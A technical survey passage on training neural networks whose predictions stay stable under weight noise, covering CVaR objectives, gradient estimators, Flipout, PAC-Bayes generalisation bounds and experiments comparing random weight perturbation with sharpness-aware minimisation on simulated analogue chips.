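Bungert and colleagues' main contribution is a geometric analysis, through which they found a flaw in the original objective. If a network misclassifies an image but correctly classifies nearly all of its perturbations, the image counts as a success under that objective. Their corrected version takes the larger of the loss on the unperturbed image and the tail loss. For two classes, this equals the ordinary error rate plus a penalty for images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under more than a fraction ρ of perturbations.

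In theory the correction prevents such images, but in experiments both versions produced them. Bungert and colleagues found no strong evidence that the corrected version produced fewer. They attribute this to estimating CVaR from a small sample. The two versions also had similar accuracy.

They also show that the CVaR of a zero-or-one error equals min(1, q/ρ), where q is the probability of an error. Applying CVaR to the label-flip indicator would therefore only rescale the flip probability, leaving the same problem with gradients. A developer has to apply it to a continuous quantity instead, such as D or the fall in the margin. There is also a theoretical reason to avoid hard thresholds. Bungert and colleagues could prove that a best classifier exists for the CVaR version, but not for the hard threshold, where classifiers with ever more finely interleaved class regions can all reach zero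 loss.

### From input noise to weight noise

The CVaR formula applies to any random quantity, so D under weight noise can replace the loss under input noise. The flaw that Bungert and colleagues found doesn't apply to the objective J, because J always includes the task loss of the noise-free network, and D counts any noisy prediction that differs from the noise-free one, even if the noisy prediction is correct.

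As ρ approaches zero, the original method approaches training against the worst perturbation within a fixed box. With Gaussian weight noise, however, the CVaR of D usually grows without limit, because the noise has no largest value.

The bigger difference is that all the images in a batch normally share each draw of weight noise. With 128 images and 20 perturbations of each, the method for input noise uses 2,560 independent perturbations, while the same computation with weight noise uses only 20. Suppose the worst 1% of weight vectors are the same for every image. A set of 20 draws includes at least one of them 18% of the time, so all 128 images have a bad draw in about 18% of steps and none has one in the rest. With input noise, an average of about 23 of the 128 images would have a draw from their own worst 1% at each step.

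With shared draws, one must also choose the order of averaging. A program can compute CVaR for each image and then average over the images, which bounds the average change probability in J. Or it can average D over the batch and then take CVaR over the draws, which targets noise that is bad for many images at once. Suppose each photograph's output changes by 2 on a different 1% of chips and doesn't change on the rest, with the changes spread evenly over all the chips. With ρ = 1%, the first calculation gives 2, but the second gives only 0.02 because the average change is the same on every chip. A manufacturer that can discard bad chips may prefer the second calculation.

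### One training step

No published method trains on exactly this penalty, but a step would combine standard operations:

1. Run the batch through the network with weights w, and compute the task loss.
2. Draw ξ and run the same batch with weights w + ξ, with dropout off in both runs.
3. Compute D for each image from the two sets of outputs.
4. Apply the surrogate to each D, average the results, multiply by λ and add the task loss.
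5. Backpropagate through both runs, discard ξ and update w.

The gradient passes through the noisy run because the program draws ξ independently of w. If a weight rises by 0.01 and the noise stays the same, the noisy weight also rises by 0.01. If the noise is proportional to the weight, the noisy weight is w(1 + ε) and changes by 1 + ε times as much as w. If the program computes D as the square root of a sum of squares, it should add a small constant under the root, because the gradient is undefined when the noise doesn't change the output.

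For example, the single ReLU with an input of 1, incoming weight u = 2 and outgoing weight v = 0.5 outputs 1. Noise of 0.1 on u and 0.3 on v changes the output to 2.1 × 0.8 = 1.68, so D is 0.68. With τ = 0.5 and a = 0.4, the hinge is 1.45. A small increase in u raises the noisy output by 0.8 times that increase and the clean output by 0.5 times, so the slope of D with respect to u is 0.3. The slope with respect to v is 2.1 − 2 = 0.1. Dividing by a gives hinge slopes of 0.75 and 0.25, so gradient descent on the hinge reduces both weights, u more than v. The task loss opposes this if the output should stay at 1.

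### Freezing the clean prediction

Some training code treats the clean output as a constant when differentiating such a penalty. In the example, this would change the slopes of D from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 2.1. The update would then push this noisy output back towards 1, mostly by reducing v, whereas the correct gradient makes the output less sensitive, mostly by reducing u.

Averaging over many draws removes the discrepancy only in special cases. For the squared change D², the two gradients have the same average if the noise doesn't shift the mean output, but the frozen gradient is far noisier. With u = v = 1 and σ = 0.01, estimating the slope for u to within 10% takes about 300 draws with the correct gradient and about 2 million with the frozen one. For the change probability, the frozen gradient is wrong even on average. If τ is two standard deviations of the output change, the correct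 slope for u is 0.11 and the frozen one is 0.16. They differ because the product of the two noise terms slightly skews the output change.

Freezing the reference also saves little computation, because the task loss already needs backpropagation through the clean run. Freezing is correct when the reference is constant, for instance when a developer fine-tunes a copy of a finished network and wants the noisy copy to match the original's predictions.

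### Separate noise for each image

When all the images in a batch share one noise draw, their gradients are correlated, so a larger batch doesn't average the noise away. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) reduces this correlation without drawing a new noise matrix for each image. It draws one noise matrix for each layer and gives each image its own random signs, one for each input and one for each output of the layer. For each image, it multiplies every noise value by the signs for its row and column. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an image needs 2,000 signs instead of a million new noise values.

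If the noise is independent across weights and symmetric around zero, flipping signs at random doesn't change its distribution. Each image therefore still gets correctly distributed noise, and the average gradient stays the same. The program doesn't need to store a separate noise matrix for each image. It multiplies the layer's inputs by the random input signs, applies the shared noise matrix, multiplies the results by the random output signs and adds them to the noise-free sums. This takes two matrix multiplications per layer instead of one, so a noisy run takes about twice as long unless the hardware does both at once.

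Wen and colleagues write the variance of the batch gradient, when N images share one noise draw, as α/N + (β + γ)(N − 1)/N, where α is the variance for a single image (not the threshold in CVaR) and β and γ come from the correlation between images. Flipout removes β. In all their networks γ was very small, so with Flipout the variance fell in proportion to 1/N, as it would if each image had its own noise.

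Flipout suits the average change probability in J, which depends only on the noise applied to each image, but not a penalty on bad chips, because the images no longer share a chip under Flipout. Correlated device errors also violate its assumptions.

The local reparameterisation trick of Kingma and colleagues is an exact alternative for fully connected layers. For a given input, Gaussian weight noise makes each of the layer's weighted sums Gaussian, so the program can draw the noise in the sums directly. With input (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, it draws one number with standard deviation 0.5 instead of two weight errors. The exact trick doesn't work for convolutional layers because they use each weight at many positions in an image.

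### A gradient without a surrogate

For Gaussian noise, there is a way to estimate the gradient of an average without differentiating the function inside it. Wen and colleagues give the formula in their account of evolution strategies, a family of methods that train networks by trying out random weight changes:

∇E[ F(w + ξ) ] = E[ F(w + ξ)·ξ ] / σ²

This score-function gradient works even if F is simply 1 when the prediction changes and 0 otherwise. The program multiplies each noise vector by its value of F, averages the results and divides by σ². The estimate points towards the noise that changes predictions, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

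The formula requires F to depend only on the noisy weights, so the clean prediction has to be held constant, which introduces the error from freezing. The variance is also very high. For the single ReLU with u = v = 1, σ = 0.01 and τ at two standard deviations, estimating the slope for u to within 10% takes about 6 million draws, compared with about 1,000 for the gradient of the best hinge. Drawing the noise in pairs, ξ and −ξ, would remove much of the variance, because usually both members of a pair change the prediction or neither does. But the total variance still grows with the number of weights, so the score-function gradient makes most sense when the program can't differentiate the network, for example because it runs on a physical chip.

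### When few draws exceed the tolerance

As training lowers the probability that noise changes a prediction, fewer draws carry information. If that probability is 0.01%, a sample of 200 draws contains no changed prediction 98% of the time. The score-function estimate of the gradient is then zero, and a narrow sigmoid or hinge has almost no gradient.

The simplest remedy is to widen the surrogate, but this loosens the bound. A developer can also train with more noise than the device will have, since doubling σ can make exceedances hundreds of times as common. Lowering the tolerance during training has a similar effect. The first-order Gaussian formula works without any exceedances, since its gradient depends only on τ and the output's standard deviation, but it is subject to the errors of the linear approximation.

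Early in training, nearly every draw may exceed τ by a wide margin, which leaves the sigmoid and the capped ratio with almost no gradient. A developer who uses a sigmoid can start with a large s and reduce it gradually. This isn't necessary with the hinge, because its slope above τ is constant.

### Frequency and severity

A change probability ignores how large a change is once it exceeds the tolerance. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) makes this objection about constrained fine-tuning of language models, where the aim is for a condition, such as a high probability of refusing a harmful request, to hold for every example. Hounie et al. argue that requiring the condition to hold only with high probability would allow arbitrarily large violations on rare examples. In their problem the randomness comes from the choice of example, but the argument applies equally to random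 weights.

Hounie and colleagues instead give each example its own slack, an amount by which it may exceed its limit, and add the average squared slack to the objective. Training also keeps a separate multiplier for each example, which sets the strength of its constraint. In experiments with small language models on refusing harmful requests, choosing when to call a tool and ranking text passages, they report fewer extreme violations with little loss of performance.

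The same idea gives a simple penalty for weight noise. If each draw may exceed τ by some slack, the smallest slack needed is max(0, D − τ), and the penalty is the average of its square over the draws. With τ = 0.4, a change of 0.41 adds 0.0001 and a change of 41 adds about 1,650. The penalty accounts for both how often and how far D exceeds τ, but it isn't an upper bound on the change probability, because small excesses add almost nothing.

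CVaR takes severity into account and keeps the guarantee. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and two networks each exceed it in 1% of noise draws, one with changes of 1.1 and the other with changes of 50. Neither changes in the remaining draws. Their CVaRs, the averages over the worst 1% of draws, are 1.1 and 50. Their best hinge bounds on the probability of exceeding the tolerance are 1.1% and 50%.

Whether this is an advantage depends on the application. If the outputs feed into a further calculation, the second network is much worse, and CVaR or the hinge will focus training on it. If only the label matters, the two networks are equally bad because they fail equally often, and a bound of 50% for a true probability of 1% is misleading. A sigmoid with s = 0.1 gives 0.7% and 1% for the same two networks. Using the total variation distance for D, which can't exceed 1, also keeps a few extreme draws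 from dominating the hinge.

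## What stability under weight noise implies for test error

A network can keep the same predictions under weight noise and still be wrong about new inputs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber nevertheless expected networks that tolerate imprecise weights to do better on new data. PAC-Bayes theorems ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") formalise this expectation by giving an upper limit on the test error, which is the error rate on new examples from the same source as the training examples.

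### A guarantee for the noisy network

A low training error is weak evidence about new data if training could choose from a vast range of weights. PAC-Bayes theorems account for this by adding a cost. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a probability distribution P over the weights, called the prior, such as a Gaussian centred on zero. After training, the developer takes a second distribution Q, which consists of the trained weights plus noise, w + ξ. The cost is the KL divergence of Q from P, here between two distributions over weights rather than over classes. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation σ for each weight, and w₀ is the centre of the prior, then

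KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

The complexity term grows with the distance between the trained weights and the centre of the prior. It falls as the noise grows, because noisier weights retain less information about the training data.

McAllester's version of the theorem concerns n random training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of these examples,

noisy test error ≤ noisy training error + 2√( 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

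where both errors are averages over the weight noise. The inequality holds for all w at once, so the developer can choose w after seeing the data. With n = 60,000 and δ = 5%, the last term is 0.04 if the KL divergence is zero and 0.37 if it is 1,000. Above about 7,500 the term exceeds 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, Langford and Caruana (2001) applied a theorem of this kind to neural networks with Gaussian noise on every weight, and presented the approach as new. They trained networks with two hidden units on only 100 or 200 examples. For each weight, they searched for the noise level that reduced training accuracy by a set amount, 5 percentage points on an artificial problem and 1 point on a real dataset. They then rescaled all the noise levels by the same factor so that the combined noise reduced accuracy by no more than that amount. A weight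 with little effect on the predictions therefore received a lot of noise and added little to the bound on test error.

Their bounds were below 100%, and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best bound they could find for a network without noise. On new data, the noise raised the error rate by less than 5 percentage points on the artificial problem and typically by about 0.5 points on the real one. However, the guarantee covers only a network that draws new weights each time it is used. A chip with flicker noise does this, but a developer who runs the trained weights on an ordinary processor needs a guarantee for w itself.

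### From the noisy network to the trained one

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, give such a guarantee for networks whose outputs are stable. They measure the margin from the correct class, as its logit minus the highest other logit, so a wrong prediction has a negative margin. Their lemma requires a prior P fixed before the data, a margin threshold γ and a stability condition: with probability at least 1/2 over the noise, every logit moves by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

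test error of w ≤ share of training margins at or below γ + 4√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

The network in deployment needs no noise. Noise matters only for the stability condition and the KL cost.

The proof discards every noise draw that violates the condition. In the remaining draws, the noise changes the gap between any two logits by less than γ/2. If the trained network misclassifies a new example, its margin there is at most zero, so the noisy margin is below γ/2. If its margin on a training example is above γ, the noisy margin is above γ/2. The trained network's test error is therefore at most the fraction of new examples on which the noisy network's margin is at or below γ/2. On the training data, that fraction is at most the fraction of examples on which the trained network's margin is at or below γ. The PAC-Bayes theorem relates the noisy network's fraction on new data to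 its fraction on the training data.

Discarding draws raises the KL divergence. If a fraction Z of the draws remains, the new divergence is at most (KL + H(Z))/Z, where H(Z) = −Z ln Z − (1 − Z) ln(1 − Z) is at most 0.7. At Z = 1/2 the divergence roughly doubles, which is why the lemma has a factor of 4 outside the square root.

By the same formula, reducing the probability of a large change from 50% to 1% roughly halves the KL term that remains after discarding the noise draws that cause one, so the square-root term falls by a factor of at most 1.4. If the network could tolerate twice the σ, the KL divergence would fall by a factor of four and the square-root term would roughly halve. A penalty that reduces the change probability at a fixed σ therefore helps this bound mainly if the network can then tolerate a larger σ.

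### Meeting the condition through layer norms

Neyshabur and colleagues derive the stability condition from the spectral norms of the layers. Consider a ReLU network with d layers, weight matrices W₁ to W_d, noise matrices U₁ to U_d and inputs of length at most B. Each layer stretches the error it receives by at most the spectral norm of its noisy weights. It also adds a new error, at most the spectral norm of its noise times the length of its input. The ReLUs never enlarge an error. If the spectral norm of each U_i is at most 1/d of that of W_i, adding up the errors gives

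‖f(x, w + ξ) − f(x, w)‖ ≤ e · B · (‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_d‖₂) · Σᵢ ‖U_i‖₂/‖W_i‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm. The constant e, about 2.72, appears because the noise can increase the stretch by a factor of 1 + 1/d in each of d layers. The inequality holds for all inputs at once, as the lemma requires.

With H units per layer, a tail bound for Gaussian matrices keeps every ‖U_i‖₂ below σ√(2H ln(4dH)) with probability at least 1/2. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can give them all the same spectral norm β without changing the outputs. The condition then holds for

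σ = γ / ( 42 d B βᵈ⁻¹ √(H ln(4dH)) )

With a prior centred on zero, the KL term is at most ‖w‖²/(2σ²). The prior must not depend on the trained weights, so Neyshabur and colleagues prepare bounds in advance for a grid of σ values and allow for the chance that any of these bounds fails.

The resulting bound contains the product of all the spectral norms. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) restates the bound and describes this product as the network's global Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output changes per unit change in the input. The proof thus bounds the effect of weight noise by assuming every layer amplifies errors as much as it can.

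The 2018 margin-distribution proof by Lyu, Wang and Zhou uses Markov's inequality at this step, with a failure probability of 1/2, the most that the lemma allows. The inequality is tighter here than in a penalty meant to make prediction changes rare. A single Gaussian output stays within τ at least half the time if its standard deviation is at most 1.48τ, but the second-moment bound allows only 0.71τ, which is 2.1 times smaller. At a failure probability of 1%, the standard deviation it allows is 3.9 times smaller than the exact limit.

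A numerical example shows the effect of the constants. Take three 100 × 100 weight matrices, each with spectral norm 1, and inputs of length at most 1. Let γ be 1, which is generous because the vector of logits also has length at most 1. The formula then gives a σ of about 0.0003. If the weight matrices resemble random ones, a typical weight is about 0.05, so the noise is about 0.6% of that. The KL divergence is then about 420 million. With 60,000 training examples, the square-root term is about 335, although no error rate can exceed 1. Bringing the term below 1 would take nearly 7 billion examples.

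For any one input, noise of this size causes a change in a logit with a standard deviation of at most about 0.0005, to first order, far below the 0.25 that the lemma allows. Neyshabur and colleagues wanted a formula that depends on the norms of the layers rather than directly on the number of weights. They acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy had computed much tighter bounds numerically, with values below 1, but those bounds apply to noisy networks.

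### What a penalty on training inputs adds

The objective J doesn't enforce the condition in the lemma. J averages the change probability over the training inputs, while the lemma requires one draw of the noise to leave the outputs nearly unchanged on every possible input. An average change probability of 0.1% on the training photographs doesn't limit the changes on other photographs.

The tolerance also has to be small compared with the margins. A tolerance of 0.4 on each logit corresponds to γ = 1.6, so the cat picture, with a margin of 0.5, counts as an error in the bound even though the network classifies it correctly. Shrinking all the logits makes the changes caused by weight noise smaller, but it doesn't improve the bound because the margins shrink too.

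Increasing σ lowers the KL term but makes the condition harder to meet. For the three-layer network, the square-root term falls below 1 only when σ exceeds about 0.1, twice the size of a typical weight. Few networks would keep their outputs stable under so much noise. In general, with N weights, n examples and a prior centred on zero, σ must exceed √(8N/n) times the root-mean-square weight for the square-root term to fall below 1. A network with as many weights as training examples would need noise 2.8 times as large as its weights, and modern networks often have far more weights than examples.

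We can derive a simpler inequality, which doesn't involve every possible input, from the earlier result that noise changes the error rate by at most the average flip probability. Applying that result to the training data and to new data, and using the PAC-Bayes theorem in between, gives

test error of w ≤ training error of w + flips on training inputs + flips on new inputs + 2√( 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

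A penalty on label flips directly lowers the second term on the right. If the training error is 1%, the flip probabilities are 2% and 3%, and the KL divergence is 1,000, the bound is about 43%, of which 37 points come from the KL term. Removing every flip would lower the bound by only 5 points.

Flips on new inputs need a separate argument because the PAC-Bayes theorem covers errors that depend only on the noisy weights, while a flip also depends on the trained weights w, which depend on the training data. A developer can estimate the flip probability from new inputs without labels, but with enough labelled new inputs it would be simpler to measure the test error.

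### Carrying stability over to new inputs

Nagarajan and Kolter use the training data to limit instability on new inputs. They call a network noise-resilient at an input if at most a fraction 1/√n of noise draws change its margin there by more than half the threshold, where n is the number of training examples. With 60,000 examples, this fraction is 0.4%. Their bound adds the share of training inputs where the network isn't resilient and the corresponding share of new inputs. Different draws may be harmful for different inputs, which the lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues doesn't allow. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, replacing the probability of 1/2 with 1/√n weakens the bound only by a logarithmic factor.

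Penalising the average change probability can limit the share of training inputs that fail this test. Let a be the average probability, over the training inputs, that noise changes the margin by more than half the threshold. By Markov's inequality, the network isn't resilient on at most a fraction a√n of the training inputs. With n = 60,000, an average of 0.01% limits this share to 2.4%, but an average of 1% gives a limit above 100%. The penalty would therefore have to make such changes very rare for this bound to be useful.

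Nagarajan and Kolter derive a network's resilience to noise on new inputs instead of assuming it, which they say would be "cheating". They start with internal properties of a ReLU network that limit the effects of noise. The layers' outputs and the gradients between layers must not be too large, and the weighted sums must stay away from zero. They order these properties so that each one is stable under noise wherever the earlier ones hold. If the first property holds with room to spare on every training input, a PAC-Bayes argument shows that it also holds on most new inputs. On those inputs the second property is stable too, so they can repeat the argument for it and then for each later property, up to the margin. Each step adds to the bound, and deeper networks need more steps.

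Nagarajan and Kolter also centre the prior on the random weights from which training starts. The KL term then depends only on how far training moved the weights, which shrinks the bound by a factor of about √H. In their networks for handwritten digits, the bound grew as 1.57ᴰ with the number of layers D, while bounds based on spectral norms grew as 2.15ᴰ. Twenty extra layers would multiply their bound by about 8,300 and the spectral-norm bounds by about 4.5 million.

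Although the bound grew more slowly, it was orders of magnitude larger than the earlier bounds in the main comparison across depths, and lower only in a separate test with 28 layers. It was large because it requires weighted sums to stay away from zero, which real networks violate. A penalty on output changes doesn't directly enforce that requirement. Nagarajan and Kolter's result therefore gives more support to the claim that stability on training data can extend to new data than to the claim that any particular penalty will lower the test error.

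### Correlated weight noise

The bounds so far use independent noise with the same σ for every weight. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) allows the noise in different weights of a layer to be correlated. Its bound is on adversarial error, the error rate when an attacker can change each input by up to a distance ε. The bound combines a robust version of the margin condition on the training data with a complexity term that depends on the correlation matrix R of the noise in each layer.

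The bound's complexity term includes −ln det R, where R is the correlation matrix of the weight noise. For two weights whose noise has correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r², so −ln det R is zero when the noise is independent and about 1.0 when r is 0.8. The complexity term also rises with the spectral norms of two smaller matrices that describe correlations between the rows and between the columns of the noise. All of these quantities are lowest when the noise is uncorrelated, so the theorem covers more kinds of noise than earlier ones but doesn't show that correlation helps.

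A second theorem writes the noise as a weighted sum of two parts, one estimated from ordinary inputs and the other from attacked ones. It assumes that the correlation matrix of this sum is the weighted average of the two parts' correlation matrices, which isn't true in general. For example, if the parts are independent and equally weighted, the covariance of the weighted sum is only half that average.

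*S2O* (second-order statistics optimisation) derives its training penalty from the theorems through several approximations. Jin and colleagues first replace the determinant and spectral norms with the sum of the squared entries of R. They prove that these quantities move together when all the correlations in a matrix are equal, and check the relationship on 10,000 simulated matrices for nine weights. They then estimate R from the inverse Hessian of the loss, approximate that Hessian as a product of two factors and keep only the factor that depends on the layer's inputs. The final penalty discourages large off-diagonal entries in a normalised inverse of that factor.

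Jin and colleagues report that this penalty improves adversarial training, but it includes no prediction change, tolerance or sampled weight noise. It also depends on training being able to change R. On an analogue chip, the device largely determines how the errors correlate, so training would instead have to make the network less sensitive to those errors.

### Training at more noise than expected in use

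For a developer of analogue chips, the noisy network is the product, so a bound on its average loss is already useful. Earlier work on such chips assumed that training noise should match the noise expected in use. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* gives a theoretical case for training at a higher level. Suppose σ_train is larger than σ_test, both are small, and the Hessian of the loss on the data distribution has a positive trace. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

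average test loss at σ_test ≤ average training loss at σ_train + C(σ_train)

where C falls as σ_train rises.

The proof starts from a PAC-Bayes bound with the same noise on both sides. To second order, Gaussian noise raises the average loss by σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian. If the trace is positive, the test loss is lower at σ_test than at σ_train, so any upper bound on the test loss at σ_train also holds at σ_test. A positive trace is plausible near the end of training, and in the paper's tests, test error rose steadily with noise over the range used. However, the theorem uses the same σ for every weight, while the paper's training method scales the noise to the largest weight in each filter.

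More training noise raises the training loss but lowers C. If C falls by more than the loss rises, the bound is tighter at σ_train than at σ_test. For k weights and n training examples, C is

√( ( (k/4) ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)) + 1/4 + ln(n/δ) + 2 ln(6n + 3k) ) / (n − 1) )

with σ equal to σ_train.

For a network of realistic size, a developer can't use the formula to choose how much noise to add. With 11 million weights, 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, C is 15.9 when the noise is 10% of the root-mean-square weight and 13.4 when it is 20%. It falls to 0.74 when the noise is ten times as large as the weights. Noise can raise an error rate by at most 1, so the bound would be lower at this last level than at either of the moderate ones, even though a network with that much noise could only guess. A tighter upper bound also doesn't imply a lower test loss. The experiments in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*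 found better accuracy with extra training noise, and they support the advice more strongly than the theorem does.

Part of the argument also applies to the change probability. In the first-order approximation, a larger σ makes the output more likely to move by more than τ, whatever the curvature of the loss, so if training brings the probability at the higher noise level below some limit, the probability at the lower level is below it too. This holds only for the inputs on which the developer measured the probability, because the PAC-Bayes step again fails for a quantity that compares the noisy network with w.

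## What experiments on noisy weights have found

Experiments on noisy weights mostly measure how much accuracy, reward or image quality a network loses. They rarely count changed predictions, so they give only indirect evidence about the probability that noise changes a prediction. Their training objectives are also affected by different noise samples than a penalty on that probability would be, and most of these objectives need correct labels.

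### Four objectives

The change-probability penalty adds a term to the task loss, whereas random weight perturbation (RWP) replaces that loss with its average over random noise ξ added to the weights w, E[L(w + ξ)]. RWP draws one ξ for each batch, computes the gradient at w + ξ and applies it to w, so a step takes about as much computation as in ordinary training.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the largest loss within a distance ρ of the trained weights w. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so SAM takes one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the batch loss fastest, ε = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖. It computes a second gradient there and uses it to update w. The two gradients must be computed one after the other, so training takes twice as long.

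Tsai and colleagues also study the worst case, but they consider the gap between two logits and limit the change in each weight separately. If no weight in the last layer changes by more than ε, the gap changes by at most 2ε times the sum of the absolute inputs to that layer. For an earlier layer, the bound also includes a factor for how much the later layers can amplify an error. They base a training loss on these bounds.

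In the two-class linear model with input (3, 4), changing each weight by at most ε = 0.1 can change the gap between the class scores by at most 1.4. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changes the gap with a standard deviation of 0.71, so this limit is only about two standard deviations. With 1,000 inputs that all equal 1, the limit is 200 and the standard deviation is 4.5. Making a wide network withstand the worst case can therefore require far more stability than making it withstand random noise.

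For analogue chips, Qin and colleagues use kth-percentile performance, a measure based on the accuracy A(w + ξ) of a whole device. It is the largest a for which P[A(w + ξ) < a] is at most k/100. With k = 1, at most 1% of devices have an accuracy below this value.

| Objective | Quantity | Labels | Draws that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change probability | L(w) + λ · average P[D > τ] | Only for L | All with D above τ, equally |
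| RWP | E[L(w + ξ)] | Yes | All, in proportion to their loss |
| SAM | Largest L(w + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ | Yes | Only the worst change |
| Worst-case margin | Largest change in a logit gap | Not for the limit itself | Only the worst change |
| Percentile performance | Accuracy that all but k% of devices reach | Yes | Those near the kth percentile |

The tail affects RWP only through the average loss. Percentile performance and the change probability both describe the tail. The change probability is how often noise causes a change larger than a fixed size, whereas percentile performance is the accuracy at a fixed percentile of noise draws.

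Markov's inequality gives a bound on percentile performance from the average flip probability. If labels flip with average probability q, at most a fraction q/s of devices have more than a share s of their labels flipped. With q = 0.1%, at most 1% of devices have more than 10% of their labels flipped, so the percentile performance at k = 1 is at most 10 points below the accuracy without noise. For the same argument to guarantee a gap of at most 2 points, q would have to be 0.02% or lower.

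### Random and worst-case training for image classifiers

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* compares RWP with SAM under Gaussian noise on the weights. Its main experiments train ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100. The noise level σ is a fraction of the largest weight in each filter, the group of weights that a convolutional layer applies across an image. (The printed formula scales the variance by this weight instead of the standard deviation. Larger weights would then reduce the relative noise, which the noise model is meant to rule out.)

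The table gives test accuracy, averaged over ten noise draws and three trained networks. Each "best" entry uses the training strength that did best at that noise level. The rising schedules start with no perturbation and increase it during training.

| Training | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.24% | 71.95% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| RWP, same σ as the test | 77.64% | 75.82% | 70.43% | 59.39% |
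| RWP, best constant σ | 77.65% | 76.26% | 71.04% | 61.36% |
| RWP, rising σ | 78.26% | 77.00% | 72.43% | 65.27% |
| SAM, best constant ρ | 79.12% | 76.82% | 66.51% | 53.61% |
| SAM, rising ρ | 79.49% | 77.13% | 68.11% | 60.24% |

SAM performs better at the two lower noise levels and RWP at the two higher ones. In tests at σ = 0.02 and 0.07, the same pattern holds for ResNets with 9 to 50 layers and for wider networks.

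SAM's lead at low noise comes mostly from better accuracy without noise. The SAM network with ρ = 0.3 drops 1.15 points, from 80.27% without noise to 79.12% at σ = 0.02. The best constant RWP network drops 1.04 points, from 78.69% to 77.65%. By this measure the two are about equally stable, and an appendix to the paper also attributes SAM's low-noise results largely to its noise-free accuracy.

At σ = 0.07, accuracy falls much further, by 15.7 points for the best constant RWP network and 27.5 for the best constant SAM network. The average flip probability is at least as large as the fall in accuracy, so noise flips at least 15.7% and 27.5% of predicted labels on average, provided that the accuracies with and without noise come from the same weights. They may not, because the experiments select the training epoch with the highest noisy test accuracy. A mismatch is more likely for SAM, whose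 noisy accuracy peaks early and then declines, than for RWP at high σ, whose noisy accuracy keeps rising until training converges.

Choosing the epoch on test data also makes the reported accuracies somewhat too high. This probably helps ordinary training and SAM more than high-noise RWP, because their accuracy peaks early. The selection is therefore unlikely to explain RWP's lead at high noise.

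Networks can also rank differently by average accuracy than by percentile performance. At σ = 0.03, SAM with the best constant ρ averages 76.82% and RWP averages 76.26%, but SAM's accuracy varies more between noise draws, with a standard deviation of 1.13 points against 0.47. If these accuracies were Gaussian, the worst 1% of devices would fall below 74.2% with SAM and below 75.2% with RWP. A manufacturer who looked only at the averages could therefore choose the wrong network, although ten draws are too few to establish what happens in the worst 1%.

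### Extra noise and rising schedules

At every noise level in the table, the best constant σ for training was higher than the σ in the test. The gain over training at the test σ was only 0.01 points at σ = 0.02, far smaller than the variation between draws, and about 2 points at σ = 0.07.

A test on Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small photographs, helps to explain the gain. With test noise of 0.05, a network trained at the same noise level had 78.8% accuracy on the training images and 48.5% on new ones. Training at 0.08 instead lowered accuracy on the training images to 68.5% but raised it on new ones to 54.3%, which fits the theoretical argument for training with extra noise.

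Too large a perturbation harms training, especially with SAM. With ρ = 0.8, SAM's accuracy at σ = 0.07 was 19%, less than half that of ordinary training. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* attributes this to small gradients. A large step in the steepest direction quickly leads training into a flat region where the loss is still high, and the weights then hardly move. Random perturbations of the strengths tested reduced the gradients much less.

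The rising schedules address this problem by keeping perturbations small early on, when the weight updates are largest. The better schedule for RWP increases the variance in proportion to the square of the training step, so the standard deviation rises linearly. The best RWP schedule at σ = 0.07 reached its full strength of 0.1 a little over halfway through training. SAM's best schedule reached ρ = 1.0 after about a quarter of training, even though a constant ρ of 0.8 had given very poor results.

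For the 50-layer ResNet at σ = 0.07, the rising schedule increased RWP's accuracy from 64.9% to 69.4%. A developer who penalises prediction changes could try the same schedule, since large noise may cause similar trouble early in training. The experiments tested the schedule only with RWP and SAM.

Training on Gaussian noise also helped when the paper tested networks under Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. At the highest noise level tested, the best network trained on Gaussian noise reached 68.0%, and the best one trained on Laplace noise reached 68.3%.

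### Simulated analogue chips

The paper also reports simulations, run in the open-source program CrossSim, of two kinds of analogue memory: resistive memory (RRAM) and a type of flash memory called SONOS. In both, the error depends on the weight's value in a more complicated way than the training noise does. The total weight error was about ten times as large for RRAM as for SONOS.

| Training | RRAM | SONOS | No noise |
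|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.61% | 79.31% | 79.31% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 68.07% | 80.28% | 80.27% |
| RWP, σ = 0.05 | 73.96% | 78.69% | 78.69% |

On RRAM, RWP raised accuracy by more than 8 points over ordinary training, and the rising schedule raised it slightly further, to 74.33%. According to the paper's text, both methods also improve on ordinary training on SONOS, but every RWP network in its results scored lower. The last two columns are practically identical, so the SONOS errors didn't reduce these networks' accuracy. SAM's advantage on SONOS comes from its higher noise-free accuracy, while RWP gives up accuracy for protection that the chip doesn't need. The errors may still have corrected some predictions and spoiled as many others, but a developer could measure the accuracy lost to device noise first to see whether such protection is worth considering.

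### Training for all but the worst devices

Qin and colleagues found combinations of weight errors, within the limits of write-and-verify, that raised the error rate to nearly 100% on representative networks. Methods that improved average accuracy gave surprisingly little protection against them. Because these combinations may be so rare that designing for them is impractical, Qin and colleagues recommend kth-percentile performance, usually with k = 1, as a more realistic target.

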